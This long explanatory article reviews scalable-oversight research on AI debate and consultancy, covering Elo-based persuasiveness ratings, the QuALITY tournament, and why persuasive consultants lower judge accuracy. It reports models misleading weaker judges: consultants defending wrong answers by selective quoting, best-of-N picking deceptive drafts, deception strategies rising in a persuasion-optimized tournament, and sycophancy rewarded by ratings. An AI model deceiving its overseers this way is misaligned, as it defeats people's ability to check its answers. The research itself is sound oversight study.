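# How judge accuracy changes with the strength of debaters and judges

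## What is measured when judge accuracy is plotted against debater strength?

Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. One line of experiments simulates this problem using questions whose answers the researchers know. One or two strong language models argue about a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, reads the arguments and chooses an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly. The researchers repeat the experiment with more and less persuasive models and plot accuracy against persuasiveness. A rising line means that more persuasive models leave the judge better informed, and a falling line means that they mislead the judge more often.

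### Why weaker judges, and why the slope matters

Companies train language models partly by having people, or models standing in for them, score outputs, and then making high-scoring outputs more likely. With human raters, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether people can do this. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't do others themselves but can still recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. In a third group, answers can have flaws too subtle for people to find, so a rating measures only how good an answer looks. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists misleading information and sycophancy (telling raters what they want to hear) among the behaviours such ratings may reward.

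The difficulty already arises in practice. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that training in areas where no program can check the answers, such as creative writing or experimental design, relies on expert labels, which are expensive, or on ratings by other models, which are error-prone. They add that a judge does more damage by accepting a bad answer, which teaches the model that flawed reasoning passes, than by rejecting a good one, which only withholds a reward.

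Models also keep improving, while human raters mostly do not. A protocol (a fixed procedure for who argues, in what order, and what the judge sees) is of limited use if it works only with current models, so the slope of the plot matters as well as its height. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, want methods that improve in step with the systems they check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say a key objective of the field is for judge accuracy to rise with AI capabilities.

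### Debate, consultancy and the two baselines

Plotting judge accuracy against debater strength is one way to test the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate as a zero-sum game, treat this as an empirical question whose answer may differ between settings. In their proposal, two AI systems argue before a human, who names as winner the one that gave the most true and useful information. Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program plays a reply, the first copy answers it, and so on to the end of the game, the novice can count the score.

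Experiments with language models use a simpler version of debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters assign two models opposite answers to a two-option question. In each of three rounds, both models write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time, then read each other's. After the third round, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

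In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question it between rounds. Michael and colleagues introduced the protocol as a worst-case picture of RLHF, in which a rater deals with a single expert who may be hiding something. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and double its length limit, so that judges start from even odds, as in debate, and can read about as much per round. Accuracy is averaged over right and wrong assignments, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50%.

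Open consultancy differs because the consultant argues for the answer it would itself choose. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the questions that came with a source text, so a judge could have scored 88% on them by always agreeing. Accuracy figures from the two forms of consultancy are therefore not directly comparable.

Two baselines put such figures in context. The unaided judge sees only the question and the answer options, and the fully informed judge also has whatever source text the debaters have. On the reading task of Khan and colleagues the unaided model judge scored 48%, about what a coin would, and the fully informed one 92.5%. Debate brought the judge to 76%, so it closed roughly three-fifths of the distance between the baselines. (Unaided humans reached 60% on the same task, presumably because the wording of the options gives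 something away.)

Without the unaided baseline, a reader could see high judge accuracy after a debate and wrongly conclude that the debate helped. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 as judge was right on 85% of questions before the debate and 79% after it, a drop that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

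### Two ways to make a judge weaker

An experimenter can put the judge at a disadvantage by letting only the debaters read a source text, which creates an information gap. The experimenter can also show everyone the same material but choose a judge who is less able at the task than the debaters, which creates a capability gap.

Much of the work on information gaps uses one dataset, QuALITY (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), which consists of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Hired writers read each text in full and wrote the questions. One group of annotators then answered without a time limit, to confirm that each question had a single clear answer. Another group had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose. If most of the hurried group got a question wrong, it went into the HARD subset, which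 holds 3,360 of the 6,737 questions. People with unlimited time score 89.1% on that subset, so questions that are hard to answer by skimming are still fairly easy for someone who has read the text.

Debate researchers filter the set further. Khan and colleagues used only science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly, and cut the four options to the correct one and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting. A judge who hasn't read the story has almost no basis for choosing between the two before the debate. The human judges of Michael and colleagues began 91% of their debates with between 45% and 55% credence in each answer. Debaters can quote the story, and Khan and colleagues used a program to mark each quotation as genuine or not, because a debater defending the wrong answer could otherwise invent a plot to support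 it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning intact, so researchers can use their best model as judge and still have something for it to learn from the debaters. But this design tests only a gap in access to information. Kenton and colleagues argue that future systems will probably exceed people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge too, and that experiments should ideally include gaps of those kinds. They also point out that in Khan and colleagues' tests, the judge did better when debaters could submit only quotations than when they could submit both quotations and arguments. Some of the accuracy on QuALITY must therefore come from debaters supplying evidence, which doesn't help a judge who already has it.

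When the debater is more capable than the judge, the unaided judge no longer scores near chance, and the experimenter has to measure the capability gap. Elasky and colleagues measure it by having the debater and judge each solve the tasks alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, their most closely matched pair solved 73.7% and 65.2%. The debater in these experiments writes its own answer, so right and wrong answers are not equally common, and a judge that always gave the same verdict could score well on plain accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two.

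### How persuasiveness becomes a number

A debater's persuasiveness is measured by its win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer it argues for, whether or not that answer is true. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues run every match twice, with the sides swapped, and average the two win rates. If debater A wins 80% of questions with one set of answers and 48% with the other, its average win rate is 64%. An average above 50% means it is the more persuasive of the pair.

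Win rates describe pairs. To place many debaters on one line, researchers fit an Elo rating, the skill score familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the formula predicts that the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400)).

When a debater rated 100 faces one rated 0, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Dividing 1 by 1.56 gives 0.64, so a 100-point lead predicts a 64% win rate. A 200-point lead predicts 76%, a 400-point lead 91%, and equal ratings 50%. The formula uses only rating differences, so the zero point is arbitrary; Khan and colleagues set Claude 2.1, an older model, to zero. A computer then searches for the ratings whose predictions are closest to the observed win rates. Fitting to a debater's matches on both sides gives its aggregate rating. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues,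 2025) uses the same formula and gives each model separate ratings as overseer and as the system trying to defeat oversight.

The formula assumes that if debater A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must beat C 76% of the time. A single number per debater cannot represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Researchers can calculate a debater's win rate and rating without knowing which answers are correct. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) applies both measures to subjective questions, which have no answer key. Measuring judge accuracy requires a key, so researchers can do it only on questions with known answers. In the situations that motivate the research, there would be no key, and developers could train models only to win. Researchers plot accuracy against debater strength to examine whether that would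 be safe. If accuracy rises with persuasiveness on questions with known answers, there is some reason to hope that it also rises on questions without them.

### What a rating implies about accuracy

To connect the two axes, Khan and colleagues treat every debater as two players. One always holds the correct answer and has a correct-side rating, C. The other always holds the incorrect answer and has an incorrect-side rating, I. When debater 1 has the correct answer and debater 2 the incorrect one, the published formula gives the chance that the judge sides with debater 1 as

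1 / (1 + 10^((I2 − C1)/400)).

The next step is a derivation from that formula. Let both debaters be copies of one model. The two ratings now belong to the same model, and the judge siding with the correct debater is the same event as the judge being right. Write A for the correct-answer advantage, C − I. Then

predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400)).

An advantage of 200 points predicts 76% accuracy, whatever the model's overall level, because the aggregate rating is no longer in the formula. The invented ratings below illustrate this. The model's average rating is 100 points higher in each of the last three rows than in the first.

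| Debater | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Advantage | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Both sides gain equally | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |
| Correct side gains more | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Incorrect side gains more | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Judge accuracy rises with debater skill only if the correct side gains more than the incorrect side. If a model gets equally better at arguing either side, judge accuracy stays the same. The curve also flattens near the top. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy takes about 70 points of advantage, while going from 90% to 95% takes about 130. Accuracy can therefore level off near the top while the advantage is still growing steadily.

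A large advantage is not always a good sign either. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, probably because their training had encouraged honesty. If a debater always conceded when wrong, the judge would be 100% accurate, but the result would not show how well the judge would do against a debater determined to lie. They therefore recommend tuning debaters for their rating over both sides rather than for judge accuracy.

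### Cross-play, self-play and the pool of opponents

Debater strength and judge accuracy are measured in different matches. Strength ratings need cross-play, meaning matches between different models, because a model that plays its own copy with the sides swapped wins half the time regardless of its skill. Accuracy comes from self-play, meaning matches between copies of one model. In cross-play, a strong debater with the right answer might easily beat a weak opponent, and the judge would look accurate because of the pairing. Self-play removes that imbalance, and it is also how Irving and colleagues meant to train debaters. Khan and colleagues used 291 questions for cross-play and a separate 400 for self-play, so their measured accuracies test the relationship on questions that weren't used for the ratings. These accuracies need not match the formula above exactly, because the formula pools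 easy and hard questions into one pair of ratings.

A gain of 100 points, or of ten percentage points in win rate, does not mean the same thing in any two of these studies, partly because each measures skill against a different pool of opponents. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters, made from four kinds of model with various aids. Kenton and colleagues used five debaters, and their printed formula has 500 where the others have 400, so a 100-point lead predicts a 61% win rate instead of 64%. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures skill as the win rate against other checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training.

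Ratings also depend on the judge. When Khan and colleagues had other models judge the same matches, the ratings changed, and stronger judges gave the debaters a wider range of ratings. Ratings also partly reflect judges' biases. GPT-4-Turbo favoured debaters who wrote more, which strict word limits were used to correct. Human judges seem to respond to different things than model judges do. Model judges rated Claude 2.1 at 79 when it used the most persuasive of four drafts, and GPT-3.5 at −60 when it used the best of sixteen. That gap predicts a 69% win rate for Claude, but the two produced very similar results with human judges.

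## Do more persuasive debaters make a judge more accurate?

In a tournament that Khan and colleagues ran in December 2023, the judge picked the right answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. Much of the later work on debate builds on this result. The tournament used one reading task and models that companies have long since replaced, so how far the result generalizes depends on the details of the experiment.

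### Twenty debaters from four models

The debaters were built on four language models: OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. To get a wider range of skill, Khan and colleagues made stronger versions of three of the models without retraining them, by having each model write more at each turn and keeping only the best of it. This produced seven debaters built on GPT-4-Turbo, seven on Claude 2.1, five on GPT-3.5-Turbo and one on Claude 1.3.

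All twenty debaters argued over QuALITY questions under the same instructions, whichever answer they had to defend. The opening statement had to give enough context for a judge who had not read the story. In the second round each debater attacked its opponent's argument, and in the third it replied to the opponent's attack. Judge accuracy was best after one or two rounds, but Khan and colleagues used three to leave room for criticism and reply. The prompts asked for about 100 words per argument. A program collected three drafts for every one it needed, so that it could reject those under 70 or over 150 words.

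The judge was supposed to trust only quotations that the program had marked as genuine, but at first its accuracy hardly changed when Khan and colleagues took finished debates and relabelled genuine quotations as unverified. They rewrote the judge's instructions until it took the labels into account. After that, accuracy was low when they relabelled the correct debater's quotations and high when they relabelled the incorrect debater's. Under the final instructions, a debater gained by quoting the story accurately, which is presumably easier for the side that the story supports.

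### Best-of-N and critique-and-refinement

In best-of-N, the debater writes N versions of its argument for the round. A scoring model, here GPT-4-Turbo, reads each version as a judge would, without access to the story, and assigns a probability to the debater's answer. Because both sides write at the same time, the scoring model can't see the opponent's real argument. It gets a stock sentence instead, in which the opponent merely insists on being right. Only the version that led to the highest probability goes into the transcript.

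In one published example, the question is how a narrator regards a man who poses as an alien to get a job. The scoring model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98% with one draft and 95.4% with another, so the first draft would be selected. The gap can be this small because many arguments look convincing when nobody has answered them.

Critique-and-refinement adds an editor. A critic model that has read the story writes several critiques of the debater's argument, each with at most two points. It might flag a repeated or inaccurate quotation and suggest a better one. A scoring model estimates whether each critique would help, and the debater rewrites its argument using the most promising critique. The two methods also combine. A debater with best-of-4 and eight critiques writes four drafts, gets eight critiques of the best draft, and writes four revisions from the best critique.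 That makes 16 pieces of writing, the same number as best-of-16. (One GPT-3.5-Turbo entrant appears with two critiques in the list of players and as best-of-2 in the results.)

### Four rounds of Swiss pairing

Pairing all 20 debaters with each other would have required 190 matches, each over hundreds of questions, so Khan and colleagues used a Swiss tournament instead. They ranked the debaters by expected strength and paired neighbours. Each pair argued both sides of the questions, and the overall winner got a point. For each later round, the program sorted the debaters by points and paired neighbours who had not yet met. A Swiss tournament with 20 players usually has five rounds, but they stopped after four because the ratings already looked representative and a fifth wasn't worth running.

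Four rounds gave 40 pairings. Each pair debated the 291 cross-play questions from both sides, which produced 80 win rates. GPT-4-Turbo judged every transcript twice, once with the answers in reverse order, because model judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Khan and colleagues used the win rates to fit aggregate, correct-side and incorrect-side ratings, then measured judge accuracy in self-play on the other 400 questions.

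We can use the published win rates for a small check on whether a single rating per debater describes the results fairly. Among the GPT-3.5-Turbo debaters, best-of-8 had a 55.6% win rate against best-of-4, and best-of-4 had a 57.9% win rate against best-of-2. These rates imply leads of 39 and 55 rating points, which predict a win rate of about 63% for best-of-8 against best-of-2. The actual rate was 61.7%. A similar prediction for the versions with one, two and four samples is off by just under four percentage points. Ratings therefore seem to describe this group of debaters reasonably well.

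### The rising line

Debaters were more persuasive with the correct answer than with the incorrect one. The correct-answer advantage was larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings, and judge accuracy in self-play rose along with it. Khan and colleagues call the correlation between aggregate rating and accuracy strong. (The correlations of about 0.99 in their appendix concern something else, the agreement between Elo and another rating system called TrueSkill.)

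GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 was at the top of the range, with a rating of 141 across the three model judges, on a scale where plain Claude 2.1 is zero. The judge was 75.6% accurate on its self-play debates, which corresponds to a correct-answer advantage of a little under 200 points under the previous section's formula for predicted accuracy. Plain GPT-3.5-Turbo was at the bottom. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, it was roughly 400 to 430 points behind the best GPT-4-Turbo debaters, based on adding up the leads implied by the match results. The best debaters would therefore win about 91% or 92% of questions against it.

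The line therefore covers a wide range of skill, but none of it exceeds what the best models of late 2023 could do with some extra sampling. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, presents the graph as evidence that developers who keep optimising the stronger AI will "be in good shape". Khan and colleagues more cautiously call it weak evidence that debate between ideal players would produce the truth. Their caution seems right, since the tournament doesn't show what would happen over the next 400 rating points. The evidence that the advantage grows with rating is also weaker than the evidence that it exists. When Kenton and colleagues fitted ratings to five other debaters, all five did better when arguing for the correct answer, but the advantage did not clearly grow with rating.

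### What made a debater stronger

Khan and colleagues published the win rate for every pairing, so we can see what each method added. The table below shows some of these win rates, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. The rating gaps in the last column were calculated by applying the Elo formula to each win rate separately, so they differ slightly from those a fit to the whole tournament would give. "Plain" means one draft and no critiques.

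| Winner | Loser | Win rate | Implied rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, plain | Claude 2.1, plain | 58.2% | 57 |
| Claude 2.1, plain | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 57.7% | 54 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 and 8 critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, plain | 55.4% | 38 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 77.4% | 214 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, plain | 59.9% | 70 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | 56.6% | 46 |
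| GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques | GPT-4-Turbo, plain | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-4 | 53.4% | 24 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-8 | 50.4% | 3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 50.5% | 3 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the base model mattered most. This is clearest for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which lost to plain Claude 2.1 even when it could choose among 16 drafts (best-of-16). The difference between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 was small enough for extra sampling to reverse it. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 finished fourth of the twenty debaters, ahead of four of the seven GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

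Best-of-N helped more than critiques did. For GPT-4-Turbo, 16 critiques barely improved on a single plain draft, while best-of-4 did clearly better with far less generated text. Khan and colleagues suggest that these models find it easier to recognise a good argument than to write a critique that improves one. They report that the gains from best-of-N levelled off at 16 samples for GPT-4-Turbo, and suspect that the higher randomness setting they used for 32 samples made the drafts too varied. The match results suggest an earlier plateau, since best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 performed almost equally well.

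Teaching debaters by example was less successful. After fine-tuning on 1,063 arguments by people who had won debates, GPT-3.5-Turbo ended up between plain GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.0. Claude 2.1 did slightly better with eight sample debates in its prompt, but with 32 it did worse than with none.

The better debaters differed mainly in how well they quoted the text. Within each model family, the versions with best-of-N or critiques used more verified quotations than the plain version. Across families, the stronger debaters preferred longer verified quotations, while the weaker ones more often repeated a quotation or invented one. Claude 2.1 quoted most often, but in short snippets. Persuasiveness on this task therefore depended partly on supporting a case with evidence from the text, which may explain why judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

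In debate, best-of-N did not help the incorrect side more than the correct side, perhaps because the opponent can reply to the chosen argument in the next round. A larger gain for the incorrect side might have been expected, because picking the best draft helps more when the drafts vary more in quality. When GPT-4-Turbo scored sets of 16 drafts, the scores varied much more for debaters with the incorrect answer. In consultancy, where no opponent replies, more persuasive models did lower judge accuracy.

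### Could something else produce the line?

The twenty debaters come from only four base models, so they are not independent observations. GPT-4-Turbo is better than GPT-3.5-Turbo at many things, including finding the relevant passage in a long story, and any of these could raise both its rating and the judge's accuracy. If such differences between models fully explained the trend, accuracy should not rise with win rate among versions of a single model. But it still did when Khan and colleagues plotted only the best-of-N versions of GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. This suggests that differences between base models are not the whole explanation, but the evidence is limited because there are only a handful of points per model and, given the plateau, several of the GPT-4-Turbo versions have almost the same skill.

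Seven debaters were built on GPT-4-Turbo, which also scored the drafts and judged the debates. A bias toward its own style of writing could therefore have put those debaters at the top. That seems unlikely, because Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts and also put the GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-8, best-of-16 and best-of-32 in the first three places.

A more serious problem is that best-of-N selects the arguments the scoring model rates most convincing, and in the tournament that model was also the judge. Khan and colleagues therefore reran the self-play debates with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 not trained to follow instructions, as the scorer, and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Accuracy fell and was less strongly linked to the debaters' ratings.

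This test is hard to interpret because GPT-4-Base favoured the first answer listed so strongly that it was a poor scorer of anything. Khan and colleagues also reused the ratings from the original tournament, although debaters may differ in skill when a different scorer chooses their arguments. They argue that the main result still holds because accuracy rose with rating under three different judges. Two of those judges had no part in choosing the arguments, which gives the claim some support. But in practice, the scorer that chooses the arguments would normally differ from the judge. If people are the final judges, developers can optimise debaters only against a model's prediction of what people find convincing, and some of the benefit may be lost.

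The judge tends to prefer longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1 for arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words in a separate tournament, ratings rose with length. But length does not match the ranking in the main tournament, which allowed 70 to 150 words. GPT-4-Turbo ranked first with arguments of about 100 words, and debaters with critiques tended to write more but did worse than those with best-of-N.

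Concessions by the incorrect debater also inflate judge accuracy. When Khan and colleagues gave that debater its own prompt with tips on deception, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater had admitted that its answer was wrong. They went back to identical prompts and had each model restate its position before the debate began. Concessions are still a poor explanation for the slope. A debater that concedes loses the match, so its rating falls while the judge's accuracy rises, which would tilt the line downwards.

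It is harder to rule out that honesty training makes a model argue less well than it could for a false answer, even when it doesn't concede. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined something similar. The study recorded the opinions of four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, then had the models debate one another in every combination, on both sides. They were more persuasive when they defended the position they had already chosen. A debater that has read the story will usually believe the correct answer, so the same tendency could account for part of the correct-answer advantage on QuALITY. Training a model to argue equally well for any answer might then remove that part of the advantage and make the judge less accurate. The evidence is mixed, though, because when a GPT-5 model compared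 single arguments in the same study, it rated those that went against the debater's opinion as better.

### The dispute over the title

The title *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is unqualified, and readers objected to it when the authors announced the paper on an online forum. One commenter wrote that "leads" suggests a general law, while "led" would have described what happened. The concern was that people in AI governance might read only the title and conclude that persuasive AI is good for the truth in general. Another commenter defended the title because titles have little room for caveats, but thought the abstract overstated the result and should have said that the finding concerned QuALITY and debaters who knew more than an otherwise similar judge.

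Valentine, one of the paper's authors, accepted the complaint about the abstract and promised to amend it. One version of the abstract names the QuALITY task, but the one that Khan and colleagues published under the same title in the proceedings of ICML, a machine learning conference, does not. Valentine also agreed that QuALITY is a narrow test and confirmed that the team had tried debate without success on other tasks, where the judge could see everything.

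The objection to the title is correct on the available evidence, because the tournament measured the slope on one dataset, with one kind of information gap and a program that checked quotations. Valentine, the co-author, went further than the critics in one respect. When asked about human debaters facing a GPT-4 judge, Valentine expected them to try strange adversarial tactics and would not have been surprised if these had completely broken the relationship between persuasiveness and accuracy. Valentine would not have counted that heavily against debate, because language models of the time were much easier to fool with such tactics than people are. Such a result would still limit how far the graph can be applied when the judge is a model.

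Commenters also disagreed about how much optimisation the tournament had applied. One was surprised that nobody had trained the debaters against the judge. Someone replied that best-of-N was a reasonable stand-in for a moderate amount of reinforcement learning, but granted that real training would optimise much harder and spread the ratings further apart.

### Replications and later tournaments

*Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming's independent replication on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the original code and GPT-4 Turbo in every role. Of 40 questions, the unaided judge answered 16 correctly (40%), the judge with debate 33 (82.5%), and a judge who had read the story 34 (85%). Debate also did better than consultancy, where the judge's accuracy averages 65% on Fleming's counts, although the post's own table gives 57.5%.

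This supports the claim that debate helps on QuALITY. It doesn't test whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate, because Fleming ran only one strength of debater, without best-of-N. Accuracy was higher with Fleming's debaters (82.5%) than with the original team's best-of-16 debaters (75.6%). But Fleming used 40 questions, which gives a standard error of about six percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

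*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to repeating the tournament. Its debaters all used the same Qwen 2.5 language model and differed only in a line of the prompt that told them how to argue. The experiment began with 35 of these strategies in seven groups, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the strategies competed in a Swiss tournament on QuALITY questions, the lower-rated half of each group dropped out, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. After 20 generations, a strategy's rating and judge accuracy on unseen questions had a correlation of 0.89.

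Because the base model never changed, this result can't be explained by differences between good and bad models, which was a concern with the original trend line. However, the correlation comes from only ten questions and the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters. One of the seven groups also consisted of deliberately weak strategies, which Reedi and colleagues kept weak by removing the best performers. Including a group of very weak debaters can produce a high correlation even if the competent ones show little trend.

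Reedi and colleagues also ran the same process but kept the strategies that made the judge most accurate. In most conditions, the strategies selected for persuasion did as well or better on new questions, and lost less accuracy between the selection questions and the new ones. The advantage was clearest with very few selection questions. With 100 questions and the 32-billion-parameter model, selecting for accuracy was slightly ahead on this measure. In one long run, deception overtook rationality as the highest-rated group of strategies in the last two generations, and Reedi and colleagues warn against selecting for persuasion alone.

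Nobody seems to have published the same graph for models released in 2025 or 2026, though researchers have used newer models to study related questions. Carro and colleagues used subjective questions, so judge accuracy can't be measured. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, every debater is Claude Opus 4.5 and only the judge varies. Elasky and colleagues used several 2026 models as debaters, on tasks where the judge sees the whole problem. They measured how well the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones rather than how often it won.

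## Why do more persuasive consultants make a judge less accurate?

When Khan and colleagues applied best-of-N to consultants instead of debaters, consultants with more drafts to choose from convinced the judge more often, and the judge was right less often. With GPT-4-Turbo consultants using the best of 16 drafts, the model judge scored 54%, compared with 48% unaided and 76% after debate.

The result matters for everyday use as well as for training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But these consultants defended a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't set out to do, and critics have asked how much of the fall in accuracy was due to that design.

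### The consultancy experiment

Each consultancy lasted three rounds, and the consultant could use up to 300 words per round. Khan and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the incorrect one.

As N grew, consultants' persuasiveness increased more when they argued for the incorrect answer than when they argued for the correct one, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues then added consultants that used critique-and-refinement, and found that accuracy also fell as win rate (how often the judge sides with the consultant) rose.

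The fitted line in that plot is weaker evidence than it looks. Khan and colleagues fitted it to the measured consultants plus one extra point, 50% accuracy at a win rate of 100%. That point is true by definition but was not observed, and it strongly affects the slope because it sits at the far end of the plot. If accuracy had been a flat 65% for all consultants, with win rates between 60% and 80%, the extra point would have tilted the line downwards anyway. It is also unclear from the caption whether the significance test included the point. The measured consultants are better evidence, especially in the separate plot of accuracy against N, where no such point could be added.

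### How accuracy depends on win rate

Let c be the chance that the judge believes a consultant defending the correct answer, and w the chance that it believes one defending the incorrect answer. With equal numbers of each,

win rate = (c + w) / 2

accuracy = (c + 1 − w) / 2.

The second formula contains 1 − w because the judge gets those questions right only by disbelieving the consultant. The table applies the formulas to invented values.

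| Consultant | c | w | Win rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95% | 50% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Less convincing on the correct side | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| More convincing on the incorrect side | 95% | 80% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| More convincing on both sides | 98.7% | 80% | 89.4% | 59.4% |
| Judge believes everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Persuasiveness can therefore raise accuracy in consultancy, as it does between the second row and the first, if the gain comes when consultants argue for the correct answer. But combining the two formulas gives accuracy = c + 1/2 − win rate, and c can't be more than 1, so accuracy can be at most 75% at a win rate of 75%, and at most 60% at a win rate of 90%. Once consultants win most of the time, winning more must eventually lower accuracy. In the experiment, consultants gained mainly in w. With best-of-16 consultants, accuracy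 was 54%, which means that the judge believed them only eight percentage points more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

In the fourth row, accuracy drops by 13 points even though the consultant improves equally on both sides, measured in odds. Initially, c is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, and w is 50%, or even odds. Quadrupling both odds gives 76 to 1 and 4 to 1, or 98.7% and 80%. Accuracy falls because c had almost no room left to rise. The formulas imply that equal gains in odds lower accuracy whenever the win rate is above 50% and raise it when the win rate is below 50%.

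Self-play debate has no such effect. The judge must reject one copy of the model whenever it accepts the other, so w is always 1 − c. The average win rate then stays at 50% however skilled the model is, and accuracy is just c. If a model gets better at sounding right in general, so does its opponent, and the gains cancel. This is also why the side-by-side plots from Khan and colleagues, which show accuracy rising in debate and falling in consultancy, have different horizontal axes. The debate axis is the win rate against a fixed opponent, plain Claude 2.1, and the consultancy axis is the rate at which the judge agrees with the consultant.

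General persuasiveness also cancels out in double consultancy, a protocol from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judge reads a case for each answer, but neither consultant sees the other's case. Comparing double consultancy with debate therefore isolates the effect of rebuttal.

### Why the incorrect side gains more

Khan and colleagues suggest that the cause is the models' earlier training with RLHF, which leaves them good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for incorrect ones. Best-of-N would then improve arguments for correct answers only a little, but could select deceptive arguments for incorrect ones. This explanation fits the finding that drafts for incorrect answers vary more in quality. In consultancy, there is also no opponent to attack the chosen draft.

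This explanation came after the results were known, and the table suggests a simpler one. If judges already believe most correct consultants, w will rise more than c even when the model isn't especially good at deception.

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study were far from believing everything, so their data help to separate the two explanations. The judges were people, and the consultants were either GPT-4 or skilled human debaters. Judges believed GPT-4 74% of the time when it defended the correct answer and 13% when it defended the incorrect one. They believed human consultants with the incorrect answer 40% of the time. Overall accuracy with human consultants was 74%, which implies that judges believed those with the correct answer about 88% of the time (c), if consultants were assigned correct and incorrect answers equally often.

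Replacing GPT-4 with people raised the win rate from about 44% to 64% and lowered accuracy from 80% to 74%. Although c had plenty of room to rise, it rose by only 14 points, while w rose by 27 and also rose more in odds. That favours the view that skill helps a lone advocate most when the advocate is wrong. The evidence is thin, however, because there were only 76 consultancies with GPT-4 and 96 with people, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Michael and colleagues also suspect that GPT-4 was a poor liar partly because of its honesty training. Judges did better when GPT-4 defended the incorrect answer than when it defended the correct one, perhaps because a clumsy lie is easy to spot, while judges may never lose their doubts about an honest consultant.

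### What judges fail to find out

Khan and colleagues examined all 161 mistaken verdicts among the 953 that human judges gave in their main test. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

The consultant would often quote passages that seemed to support its answer and avoid the ones that would disprove it. Judges did ask for contrary evidence, but when none appeared they couldn't tell what that meant, since an honest consultant would have none to show either. Simple gullibility was much less common: in 14% of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had gone along with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. (A verdict could have several causes.)

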